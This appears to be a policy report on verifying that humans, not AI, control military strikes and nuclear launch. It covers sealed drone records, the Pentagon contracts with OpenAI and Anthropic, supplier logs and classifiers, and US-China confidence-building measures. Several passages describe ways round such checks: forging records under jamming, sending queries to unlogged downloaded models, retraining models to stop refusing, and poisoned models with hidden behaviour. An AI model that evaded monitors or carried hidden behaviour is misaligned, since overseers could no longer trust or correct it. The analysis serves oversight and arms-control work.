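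Altmann's other warning sign could help there. If a swarm splits into many groups that attack independently, controlling them all might take an unrealistic number of operators. Suppose 60 drones each attack a different target within one minute, and an operator needs 20 seconds per target. The state would need at least 20 operators working at once. If inspectors knew that it had only five consoles in the area, they would have strong reason to doubt that operators controlled every attack.

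Inspectors could also look for attacks missing from the records. Altmann suggests interviewing witnesses and searching the internet, where videos of an attack might appear within hours. If a video showed a drone strike but the state had no identifier for that time, the organisation could ask why. In *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, Kallenborn (2025) also argues for checks after an attack, but draws on drone forensics. Wreckage is especially useful because it is outside the control of the state that sent the drone. Investigators can sometimes recover software and flight logs from the drone's memory.

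Jamming is harder to deal with. Armed forces want autonomous drones partly because an enemy can cut the radio link to an operator. Suppose an operator presses "fire" during jamming, and the drone never receives the command but attacks on its own at about the same time. The console's box would contain a normal identifier, and only the drone's box would lack one. If inspectors accepted jamming as an excuse, a state could disguise autonomous attacks this way whenever the link was down. If they rejected it, an honest state would fail the check each time the enemy jammed the link just after a real command. Sending the code with the command would help, because any drone that received the command would also have the code.

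Gubrud expected the scheme to deter states from using fully autonomous weapons, especially if combined with routine inspections and national intelligence. Deterrence is plausible for a state that would use them regularly, since it would have to keep many forged records consistent with the evidence on the ground. It is less plausible for a state that saves the autonomous mode for one large surprise attack, because the check would come months later, when the result of the war might already be clear.

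### Why nuclear launch is different

The scheme suits conventional targeting because armed forces carry out many strikes and usually survive to answer questions about them. No one gives a nuclear launch order in peacetime, so there would be no real orders to record. A promise to hand over the records a year after a nuclear war would also do little to reassure a rival, which wants to know beforehand whether a machine could start such a war.

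A delay also protects nuclear secrets less well than it protects video of a vehicle, which has little military value after a year. Launch procedures can stay the same for decades, so knowing how long a crew needs to authenticate an order would be as useful to an enemy next year as it is today.

A nuclear state could record exercises and missile tests. Its crews rehearse launches regularly, and the United States fires unarmed Minuteman III missiles from California in most years. A glass box on the console could show that an officer entered the command and that the equipment acted only after receiving it. A test launch could also provide a matching record from the missile's side.

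A drill in which the officer refuses would be more informative. The host would run the exercise up to the point of authorisation, and the officer would do nothing. If the equipment still sent a launch message, then clearly no human would be in the loop. If it sent nothing, the rival would have evidence that the equipment waits for a person, at least during exercises. The rival could choose which of the year's drills should end in a refusal and tell the host only once the drill had begun, so that the host couldn't prepare special equipment. The record would also show whether the standing procedures allow a refusal, which outsiders couldn't tell about the Soviet Perimeter crew.

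The host could limit what it reveals by hashing each part of the record separately, because inspectors would need the whole record to check a single hash of it. The host could then hand over the view of the officer's hands and the times of the commands, but withhold the screen. If it did, it could not show that the screen contained no advice from a model.

Like other tests, an exercise can't rule out the possibility that software detects a drill and behaves differently in an emergency. The people taking part also know it is a drill, so an officer who calmly questions a model's warning in an exercise might accept it when real missiles seem to be ten minutes away.

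### Verification in the autonomous weapons talks

No state is publicly known to have adopted the glass-box scheme. Gubrud wrote in 2014 that the original paper had "not received wide recognition", though a UN advisory board on disarmament saw the two physicists' diagram of the scheme that year. *Verifying LAWS Regulation* (2019), by the international research panel iPRAW, discussed the challenges of verification for policymakers but didn't aim to propose a system.

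States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. *Draft Protocol VI* (2022), by Argentina and ten other states, would require each country to make rules for the "due register, tracking and analysis" of its autonomous weapons and to report on its compliance every year. A government could keep sealed records under those rules, but the draft doesn't require them or provide inspectors to check them.

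The expert group that prepared the latest talks left investigation to each state. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's working draft from December 2025, said states must have "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate and report incidents that may have broken the laws of war. On 3 September 2026 the group's chair presented a shorter version of one paragraph. According to the automatic transcript in United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair said it now contained only what was needed "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". An international organisation would interfere much more if it asked for videos of individual attacks.

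The group adopted its final report by consensus the next day. The chair later summarised the agreed elements as human judgment and control, measures to reduce risk, and accountability, but did not list verification. The transcript, United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, also records Russia's position that states should decide for themselves what form human control takes. According to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated that the text should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. On that reading, a state could lawfully use a weapon in an attack where there was no operator's command to record.

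The agreed definition doesn't fit the scheme well either. It covers any combination of weapons and technology that is "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target without an operator's intervention, in a way that results in loss of life. A drone with an unused autonomous mode could meet that definition even if sealed records showed that a human ordered every shot it had fired. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) adds that in a network of sensors, computers and weapons, different components may find, validate and attack each target. Boxes on the console and the weapon would then miss some of the computers that shaped the decision.

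On 21 November 2026, governments at the review conference in Geneva agreed to give experts two years to draft international rules on autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). They left open whether the rules would be legally binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributed the lack of a treaty mandate to American and Russian opposition.

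The drafters could still add sealed records. Altmann argues that the technology would not be a major obstacle, since armed forces already routinely record their remote-controlled attacks and the extra cost would be negligible compared with that of the weapons. He sees political will as the main problem. Uppsala University (2026) is more pessimistic about political will, arguing that verification has depended on mutual trust at a time of high mutual vulnerability, and that this time has passed.

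Without a binding treaty, there might be no organisation to collect the identifiers. Altmann suggests that states could start voluntarily by giving their hashes to a trusted intermediary, which would confirm on request that a recording is authentic. A state accused of letting a drone choose its own target could then release the video, and the intermediary could confirm that the state hadn't edited it after the accusation.

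## What an AI company can show about the use of its models

An intermediary that holds a state's hashes can only confirm records that the state chose to make. The company that supplies an AI model may have its own evidence, such as a log of the requests the model received. In 2026, OpenAI said it would be able to check for itself whether the Pentagon kept to agreed limits, while Anthropic told two courts that it could not see what the Pentagon did with its model.

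### Two arrangements with the Pentagon

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) names three "red lines", which prohibit using the company's technology for mass surveillance inside the United States, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system.

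OpenAI's model runs only in the cloud, so military users send requests over a network and never hold a copy. OpenAI runs the safety software around it, including classifiers, which are programs meant to detect forbidden uses. OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work alongside the government. The company said this arrangement would let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed".

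That was a forecast. During the Iran war, thezvi wrote in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that Claude was still the only model running on classified networks and that OpenAI's was not yet ready.

Anthropic had supplied American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's role ended when it handed the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor. After that it could not read the prompts, change the model or shut it down. A monitoring program in Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic has no access to the scores and the program cannot block anything. The company's bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass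 surveillance of Americans were purely contractual.

In an April filing reported by Newsday, Anthropic had also told the federal appeals court in Washington that it could not manipulate Claude inside classified networks. Axios' *Anthropic* adds that the company said it had no visibility or "kill switch" after deployment.

Anthropic's account has been better tested than OpenAI's. The government runs the systems in question and had a strong reason to contradict Anthropic in court, but the judge in California found that the government had offered no evidence to the contrary. OpenAI made its claim in an announcement, with no opposing party to contest it.

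OpenAI's arrangement could still catch some violations, but classifiers make mistakes. Suppose military users send a million requests a day, of which 100 cross a red line. If the classifier catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, it will miss ten violations and flag about 10,090 requests, only 90 of which will be real violations. At five minutes each, reviewing all the flagged requests would take about 105 people working eight-hour days.

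A more accurate classifier would reduce that workload, but it still wouldn't show how an answer is used. An officer might ask the model to rank forty sites by military value and then study the list for a week, while a program might send the same request and pass the first site straight to a launcher. OpenAI would need to know what was connected to its model to tell the two apart.

### Whether autonomous weapons need a model on board

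OpenAI argues that a cloud-only model could not power fully autonomous weapons because these would require "edge deployment", which means running the model on the weapon itself or on a device near it. This is a good argument about a drone that has to find a moving vehicle while the enemy jams its radio, because the drone can't reach a data centre.

This argument is weak for weapons that stay in contact with a remote operator. American crews have flown Reaper drones over other continents from bases in Nevada, using satellite links with a delay of a second or two. The same kind of link could carry commands from a model. A large language model might fly a drone badly, but it could choose the target and leave the flying to ordinary software.

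Some weapons need even less contact. A cruise missile flying at 800 kilometres an hour takes about 37 minutes to reach a building 500 kilometres away, so a remote model that spends 30 seconds choosing the building adds little more than 1 percent to that time. The missile then needs only the coordinates and its normal guidance system. If software passed the model's choice to the launcher without waiting for an officer, the combined system would select and attack a target by itself, with no AI model on the missile. The definition agreed in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons could cover such a system because it includes combinations of weapons and other technology.

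Keeping the model in the cloud rules out autonomous weapons that run it on board. To rule out weapons that connect to it remotely, someone has to trace the links between the cloud service and the launcher, as in an architecture audit.

A remote model can also influence a strike that a person approves. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) lists intelligence analysis, simulation and operational planning among Claude's military uses. In a targeting process, a model used for such work could pick out a building from reports, rank it above others, suggest a weapon and draft the summary that the commander reads. None of this would break OpenAI's rule on autonomous weapons, but it would be false to claim that the commander relied on no information from AI.

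The cloud model could even write the software for an armed drone, or label 100,000 photographs of vehicles to train a recognition model small enough to run on the drone. OpenAI could still say truthfully that it had put no model on an edge device.

### What the contract forbids

OpenAI's published contract language is narrower than the company's red line. It allows the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes". The commitment that the system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" applies only where a law, a regulation or the Pentagon's own policy requires human control.

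The clause forbids the model from directing a weapon only if a law, regulation or policy requires human control of that weapon. The main policy is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, which requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every attack, and it sets out a procedure for senior officials to approve autonomous weapons. A lawyer could argue that "appropriate" judgment sometimes means human control, or that a commander exercises enough judgment by switching the weapon on.

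The word "independently" narrows the ban further. A model that proposes each target to an officer, who accepts within seconds, is arguably not directing anything independently. The next clause bars the system from taking over other high-stakes decisions only where the same authorities require human approval. The contract also requires rigorous testing of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, a requirement that would be unnecessary if it banned such uses altogether.

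OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies on autonomous weapons as they exist today, so the Pentagon can't loosen the limits by rewriting its own policy. But in the published passage, the directive's date, 25 January 2023, appears only in the sentence about testing, and the condition about human control has no date. Other parts of the contract may set one, but readers of the published text can't be sure.

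If the Pentagon breaks the terms, OpenAI can end the contract. That would stop later use of the model, but it would not by itself show the public what had happened.

Anthropic wanted a ban without this condition, which made its wording stricter than the wording OpenAI accepted. Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate both selecting and engaging targets, and said that today's models were not reliable enough for them. But Anthropic had no means of checking compliance, while OpenAI kept more ability to do so. Even if the Pentagon kept either promise perfectly, that would show at most that the company's model had no authority over the attack.

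### What the released contracts add

In September 2026 The Intercept published more than 400 pages of contract documents it obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. Most of the documents concern the prototype deals the Pentagon signed in July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Pentagon's digital and AI office said each deal was worth up to $200 million and would help develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself (CDAO, 2025).

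Biddle (2026) reported in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that all four agreements contain an "information sharing" provision for two-way data exchange between the company and the military. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting", and the documents describe how the companies were expected to influence the military's use of their technology. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told The Intercept that engineers were working "in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing.

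This is consistent with Anthropic's statement that it can't read prompts, because an engineer can help design a targeting tool without ever seeing a live request. But that engineer may know where the tool's output goes, which a prompt log would not show. Auditors looking for an automated path from a model to a weapon would learn a lot from interviewing these engineers.

The public would learn much less, because cleared staff can't freely discuss classified work. OpenAI's description of its staff as "in the loop" could also mislead people. It means that they help run and improve the system. OpenAI doesn't say in the announcement that they approve individual attacks, as a human in the loop of a weapon does.

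Biddle's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes the most disputed passage, a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates" in a contract version numbered P00003. A separate document, which OpenAI and the government signed on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed to a version with that number. OpenAI says that the released text was an earlier draft, that the company rejected the request, and that the final contract does not contain it.

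The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the released documents is marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the text was the signed version but withdrew the confirmation a few hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. The lawyer said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

The wording matters because a model's refusal works even if nobody is monitoring the request. In 2025, for example, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the commercial version. If a model were trained to refuse almost nothing, only the classifiers and staff would be left to catch forbidden uses. The dispute also shows that a contract is weak public evidence. Even after a lawsuit, outsiders could not establish which text was in force, and many of the pages were heavily redacted.

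### When a supplier's access counts as a security risk

A supplier can vouch for how a customer uses its model only if it can see that use. But the customer may worry that a supplier that can watch an operation could also interfere with it. This worry was central to the Pentagon's first explanation of why it excluded Anthropic.

Anthropic and the Pentagon had been negotiating a new contract, which the Pentagon insisted must allow all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. After it refused the final demand on 26 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to designate the company a "supply chain risk".

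Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, gave the reasons in a memo. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and accused the company of demanding "an approval role in the operational decision chain". In a later declaration, he traced this accusation to a December 2025 meeting at which he said Anthropic's leaders had told officials to call in real time if they needed an exception to a red line. The California court found no evidence that the company had sought any restriction on operational decisions apart from its usage policy.

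Michael's other example was that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. The question counted against the company even though Amodei told the Pentagon that it had no objection to that use, and Michael identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop it.

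Anthropic answered that it could not do what the memo described as a risk. It said that a deployed Claude model is static and that the company can't access it. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic has to train and deliver a replacement, which the Pentagon and cloud companies test before anyone uses it.

The government then changed its argument. It said in court papers that the danger was a "poisoned" new version, and that real-time access was not its "true concern". The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* quotes the government's lawyer, Eric Hamilton, telling a court that Anthropic might "manipulate the software" so that it didn't work as the Pentagon expected.

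Poisoning is possible in principle, because a model can pass tests and still have hidden behaviour. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the argument depended on having a reason to distrust Anthropic in particular.

On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in California set aside the supply chain risk designation made under one federal law. That law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. She held that this definition refers to covert acts, and that a company that openly insists on contract terms is not a saboteur. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond.

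On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld a second exclusion of Anthropic, as Defense News reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). This exclusion rested on a broader law from 2018. Two of the three judges read that law to cover anyone who might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, writing that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". In their view, the lack of a kill switch didn't help the company, because Anthropic shapes each new version through training and the Pentagon can't use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covered deceptive subversion and not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions.

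The majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower law, so both rulings can stand. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably agree. Until it does, the exclusion remains in force.

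The case is weaker evidence of a conflict between visibility and security than the memo suggests. The Pentagon accepted OpenAI's arrangement even though OpenAI can update classifiers on a running system, which is more control than Anthropic ever had. The appeals court also concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term. The Pentagon seems to tolerate access by suppliers that accept its terms.

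That tolerance may end if there is a disagreement. A classifier that blocks a military request denies a function of the product, so on the majority's reading it could make OpenAI a supply chain risk too. CCIA, an industry association, warned in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling increases uncertainty for contractors in general. A supplier that wants to keep its contracts now has a reason to see less of how its product is used and to ask fewer questions.

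The conflict would be less severe if the supplier had access without control. The Pentagon could keep the logs on its own network and let a cleared auditor read them, perhaps from Congress's Government Accountability Office. Claude Gov already records risk scores that Anthropic can't access, so part of the system exists. The auditor could report violations but not block requests or alter the model. This might satisfy Congress, but a rival state would have little reason to trust an American auditor.

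### What logs, access lists, network limits and audits can support

The table compares the main kinds of evidence with the strengths of absence claim. Each row applies only to the supplier's own model.

| Evidence | Claim it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Usage logs: requests and answers, with times and accounts | No AI information from this model in a named decision | The log may be incomplete, or auditors may not recognise the target in it |
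| Access lists: the people and programs allowed to use the model | No AI authority, if no program that can approve or fire has access | A permitted program may forward answers to one that isn't on the list |
| Network restrictions: the computers that can reach the model | No machine path, if auditors also trace every onward link | The supplier usually controls only its own end |
| Outside audits | The same claim as the records they examine | The auditor may not receive all the records |

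Suppose the Pentagon says that a particular model played no part in choosing a radar station that American aircraft bombed. Auditors could search the logs for the station's name, its number in the target database and any coordinates within a kilometre of it. A single answer recommending the station would refute the claim.

Finding no match would be weaker evidence. An analyst may have uploaded a photograph without coordinates, or someone may have asked the model about the station years earlier. The Minab school had been in a target database long before the strike, so a search of the last month's requests would not have gone back nearly far enough. Auditors would also need to know how long the supplier keeps its logs and whether any users can turn logging off.

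The supplier could also alter its logs, to avoid a scandal that might drive customers away. It could reduce suspicion of this by giving an outsider a hash of each day's log, as in the scheme for drone strikes. Attestation could help show that the approved logging software was running. Neither measure would reveal a request that bypassed the logged service.

Access lists are easier to check because they are short. If the only accounts belong to forty named analysts, no account connects the model directly to a launcher. But an analyst can let a script use their account, and the script can copy the model's answers into another system. To find such scripts, auditors could look for accounts that send requests at perfectly regular intervals or all night.

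A supplier's evidence is weakest for the claim that no AI was used in development. Its logs might show that a weapons contractor's accounts never requested code, but the contractor's programmers could still have used a personal account or another company's coding assistant.

### Other suppliers, integrators and public weights

Perfect records from one company would still not cover most of the AI the military uses. By May 2026 the Pentagon had signed contracts to use models from OpenAI, Google, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Reflection AI in secure systems, according to Financial Radars' *After Rift With Anthropic, DOD Signs With 7 New AI Firms* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. To show that AI played no part in a decision, the Pentagon would need evidence about all seven companies' models, any Anthropic models still in use and any models of its own. If each company's statement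 has a 95 percent chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the chance that all seven statements are right is about 70 percent.

An *integrator*, a company that builds models into a larger product, often sits between the supplier and the officer, as Palantir does in Maven. The integrator's software controls which data goes to which model and what happens to the answer. It might use one model to summarise reports, a second to identify objects in images, and ordinary software to combine the results into a ranking. The supplier of the first model would at best see a request to summarise reports, and would not know that the summary had moved a building up a target list.

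The integrator is therefore a better source for that part of the process. Palantir could record which model contributed to each field on the officer's screen. But it could not say what an analyst had typed into another company's chatbot before opening Maven, and it also has its own contracts to protect.

A supplier has no record of how models with public weights are used. Anyone can download Nvidia's Nemotron models, for example, and run them on a private computer without an account, a usage log or a company classifier. Armed forces can also retrain such a model to stop refusing requests. The publisher may know how many people downloaded the file, but not which copy ended up in a command post.

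A clean log from a commercial supplier doesn't rule out the use of AI in a decision, because officials who know that auditors will search OpenAI's records can put a sensitive question to a downloaded model instead. To detect that, a verifier needs access to the host's own computers, which the supplier can't provide.

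## Confidence-building measures where inspection is refused

Few nuclear-armed states will let a rival search the computers in their command posts. A state that refuses can still take a *confidence-building measure*, a voluntary step that reduces suspicion without full verification. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classifies the AI talks that the United States and China agreed to hold in September 2026 as confidence-building measures, because they include no means of verification or enforcement.

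### How an unverified measure can inform a rival

A rival learns very little from a statement that a dishonest host would make as readily as an honest one. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the host has kept AI out of its launch decisions. If every honest host and 95 percent of dishonest hosts would sign a declaration to that effect, a signature raises the rival's estimate only to 51 percent. If 90 percent of honest hosts but only 30 percent of dishonest ones would take some other step, seeing the host take it raises the estimate to 75 percent.

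A confidence-building measure is informative only if it is harder or riskier for a dishonest host than for an honest one. A summit is equally easy for both. A public law that requires human control places little burden on an honest host, but a host that secretly breaks it needs the help of officials who might refuse or reveal the violation.

A breach is more likely to be exposed if more people know about it. If 200 people know, and each independently has a 1 in 200 chance of exposing it in a given year, the chance that somebody does is about 63 percent. If fear of punishment cuts each person's chance to 1 in 10,000, the overall chance falls to about 2 percent. From 1987, members of the Biological Weapons Convention exchanged annual reports on their high-security laboratories, but nobody checked the reports. The Soviet Union took part while running a secret weapons programme with tens of thousands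 of staff. That programme was about 15 years old when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and described it.

A measure can also give rivals a shared vocabulary, which lets each side work out what would make the other's claims false, though it doesn't make those claims more likely to be true.

Statements that are easy to make can mislead an adversary. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes a table-top exercise that the Institute for Security and Technology ran for the US State Department. Some players suggested telling the adversary that their own AI systems were still in research and development. But players were also willing to leave the systems switched on during a crisis, partly to see how well they worked, so an adversary who believed the message would have been wrong about what was running.

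### The Institute for Security and Technology's scale

Wehsener and colleagues sort the measures that came out of the exercise into four groups: limits on AI in weapons and command systems, standards for safe use, crisis communication, and education and knowledge sharing. They rank versions of each measure by how much effort and international collaboration they require. In the last column of the table, they consider what a rival would gain from the more demanding version.

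| Measure | Less effort | More effort | What a rival gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on AI in nuclear command | An official says the United States would not build an AI "Dead Hand" | Nuclear-armed states sign an agreement | Common wording, but no evidence |
| Testing standards | An official promises internal standards for nuclear systems | States agree on standards and accept inspections | Evidence from inspectors |
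| Human control | An official says all launch-related AI will have a human in the loop | An agreement requires this for certain systems | A list of the systems covered |
| Crisis communication | An ambassador sends a counterpart a WhatsApp message | Three presidents share a hotline | An explanation from someone with authority |
| Doctrine | An official explains how AI affects strategic stability | States exchange shared definitions | Claims that both sides can compare |

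The scale doesn't rate how much a rival would learn. It would rank a vague agreement among nine states above a detailed review that one government published of its own command system, because that government acted alone, even though a rival could easily learn more from the review.

### Common definitions and lists of excluded functions

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have convened unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts on AI and national security since 2019. According to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, each team wrote its own list of terms so that the other could understand exactly what it meant. As of October 2025, the teams had not agreed on a joint list. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) reports that the Chinese side had begun to spell out what it meant by "meaningful human control", a term missing from the American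 vocabulary.

Two separate glossaries may be more useful to a verifier than a joint one, because negotiators can agree on a phrase by leaving it vague. Separate glossaries could show, for example, that one side's definition of human control requires a person to approve each act, while the other's requires only that someone be able to stop it.

In September 2026, two participants in the talks published proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) reports that Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a shared definition of meaningful human control, so that the two countries can't use identical language to justify different levels of autonomy. Jiang would also forbid AI from independently deciding to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attacking nuclear command systems, and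 would protect infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare. Melanie Sisson of Brookings would let only humans start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command system or strategically important infrastructure. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

Under the rule on cyberattacks, the host claims that its hackers are not doing what the rule forbids, and a rival could gather some evidence about that claim. A country that detects an intruder in its command network knows it has been attacked, although it may not be able to tell whether a person ordered the attack. It would have no such sign if the other side used a model to rank targets inside its own headquarters.

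Exclusion lists work better if they name functions instead of software. Technical experts in the table-top exercise pointed out that officers could use the same algorithm either to suggest ideas that a person then checks or to confirm an idea that a person already has. The second use is riskier because officers treat the output as verified. A list that excluded a program by name would miss this distinction, and the host could evade it by renaming the program. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su and Chernavskikh, 2025) similarly calls for clear red lines on the extent and type of AI integration.

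### Doctrine, safeguards and notification of changes

Wehsener and colleagues also propose exchanges of doctrine, in which each side explains how it thinks about strategic stability and the role of AI. For an absence claim, the useful part would be the standing rules for a launch, which set out who assesses a warning, who may recommend an option and whether an officer may refuse. The rules would not show whether crews follow them, but a rival's intelligence analysts could compare them with intercepted messages, exercises and defectors' accounts.

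Briefings on safeguards would cover how the host prevents errors and unauthorised use. Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states develop common ways to assess AI risks and share safety practices. They cite a past example of cooperation on permissive action links, which are locks that stop anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. These locks are relatively easy to discuss with a rival because knowing they exist doesn't reveal the code.

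The host could base a briefing on public tests. Perry World House notes that commercial developers have already made some of their AI standards and testing practices public, so an agreement can refer to them without exposing classified programmes. A host might say that its warning software passed a published test with false sensor data. The rival could run the same test on its own software to learn how demanding it is, though it would still have to take the host's word for the result. The host would also be admitting that AI helps to produce its warnings, so the briefing could support a claim that AI has no authority over the decision but would refute a claim that AI provides no information for it.

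Notification is harder to adapt. Guerra (2025) recommends joint missile notification systems, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to announce tests of their long-range ballistic missiles at least a day ahead. Each side's satellites could detect an unannounced launch, but satellites cannot detect a software update in a bunker. A host could still promise to report any new AI function in its command system within, say, 30 days. If a rival later learned of an unreported function from a leak or a contract, it could cite a specific broken promise.

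Perry World House argues that such notices can keep up with the technology because armed forces adopt AI much more slowly than companies develop it. That is plausible for nuclear command, where equipment can stay in service for decades, but less so for conventional targeting, where the Pentagon changed the suppliers of its models within months in 2026.

### National fail-safe reviews

A *fail-safe review* is a periodic, independent examination of whether a state's nuclear systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Su and colleagues say the United States conducted one in 2022 and recommend that future reviews consider failures of AI models. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for such reviews in every nuclear-armed state.

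According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, AI undermines three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems mostly behave as designed, that human judgment stays central and that engineers can test the technology adequately. AI developers rarely understand nuclear operations and many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI, so reviewers would need both kinds of expertise. They would also have to look beyond the launch system to intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) also wants oversight of the American arsenal to cover AI.

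A review would benefit the host first, because the host may not know where its own systems use AI. It needs no agreement with a rival, and it creates a group of people with wide access who could recognise a later breach.

A foreign government would see only what the host published. A single sentence stating that the review had found no problems would add almost nothing to a declaration. The host could instead publish a summary of how many systems the reviewers examined, how many contained AI, and how many recommendations the armed forces had carried out. The most credible summary would probably include some embarrassing faults, because a host that wanted only to look good would have little reason to admit them. But a host might also admit small faults to hide a large one.

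### Joint exercises and crisis channels

Participants in the Institute for Security and Technology's study wanted governments, companies and universities from different countries to test for weaknesses together. Rivals could do this in a joint exercise using invented systems. For example, officials from both sides might be told that an AI system had interfered with a nuclear command network and have ten minutes to decide how to respond. Each side would see what evidence the other asked for, how much it trusted a machine's warning and whom it tried to call. Officials might behave differently with a rival watching, and neither side would learn anything about real equipment.

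Unofficial meetings can continue when official relations are bad. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes a dialogue on nuclear risks among experts from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France that ran from January 2022 to December 2024, almost entirely during Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine.

Governments have made the most progress on crisis channels. Jiang proposed a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents. A government could use it to explain that its AI had malfunctioned or acted without orders, or to say that the government did not yet know what had happened. In September 2026 the United States announced that it and China would set up a communication channel for incidents involving "super intelligence" and a dialogue, with the next session due by November. According to Lonergan, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the aim as moving "from opaque to more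 transparency". In its account of the same summit, China said that AI must stay under human control.

An attacker could also call the hotline and say that the attack was an accident. The message becomes informative if the caller adds something the other side can check. If the caller says engineers will shut down the system at 14:20 and the intrusion stops then, the caller evidently has some control over it. This doesn't prove that the intrusion started by accident, but it gives the other side a reason to wait.

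The channel also needs someone to answer. Baptista and Chen cite Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who doubts that the existing military hotline is useful, because Chinese officials refused American calls about the suspected spy balloon in February 2023. Freeman wrote that Chinese officials don't want to communicate until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the two governments need to get into the habit of talking before an emergency. Routine calls about minor incidents might help, since junior officers would already have permission to make them.

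### US law on human control

The United States has also put into law the principle of keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, cited in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, sets out a policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Under this policy, a model could still classify the warning, rank the options and draft the briefing.

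A statement of policy sets an aim for the government, but it does not by itself make a violation a crime or give a foreign government any right to check compliance. A funding ban has more force because officials who knowingly break one can face prosecution. A bill introduced in 2023 would have prohibited the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous weapons system, but Congress did not pass it.

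Congress oversees the policy, mainly through the armed services committees of the House and Senate. The committees can question commanders in closed hearings, demand documents and withhold money. But members of Congress asked for months about AI's role in the Minab school strike without getting a full answer, so a foreign government might reasonably doubt that Congress would learn of a hidden AI function in a far more secret system.

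The law still provides some evidence. Congress would normally have to vote in public to repeal it, so a rival would see that something might be about to change. The law also gives military lawyers and engineers grounds to object to a design that leaves people out of the decision.

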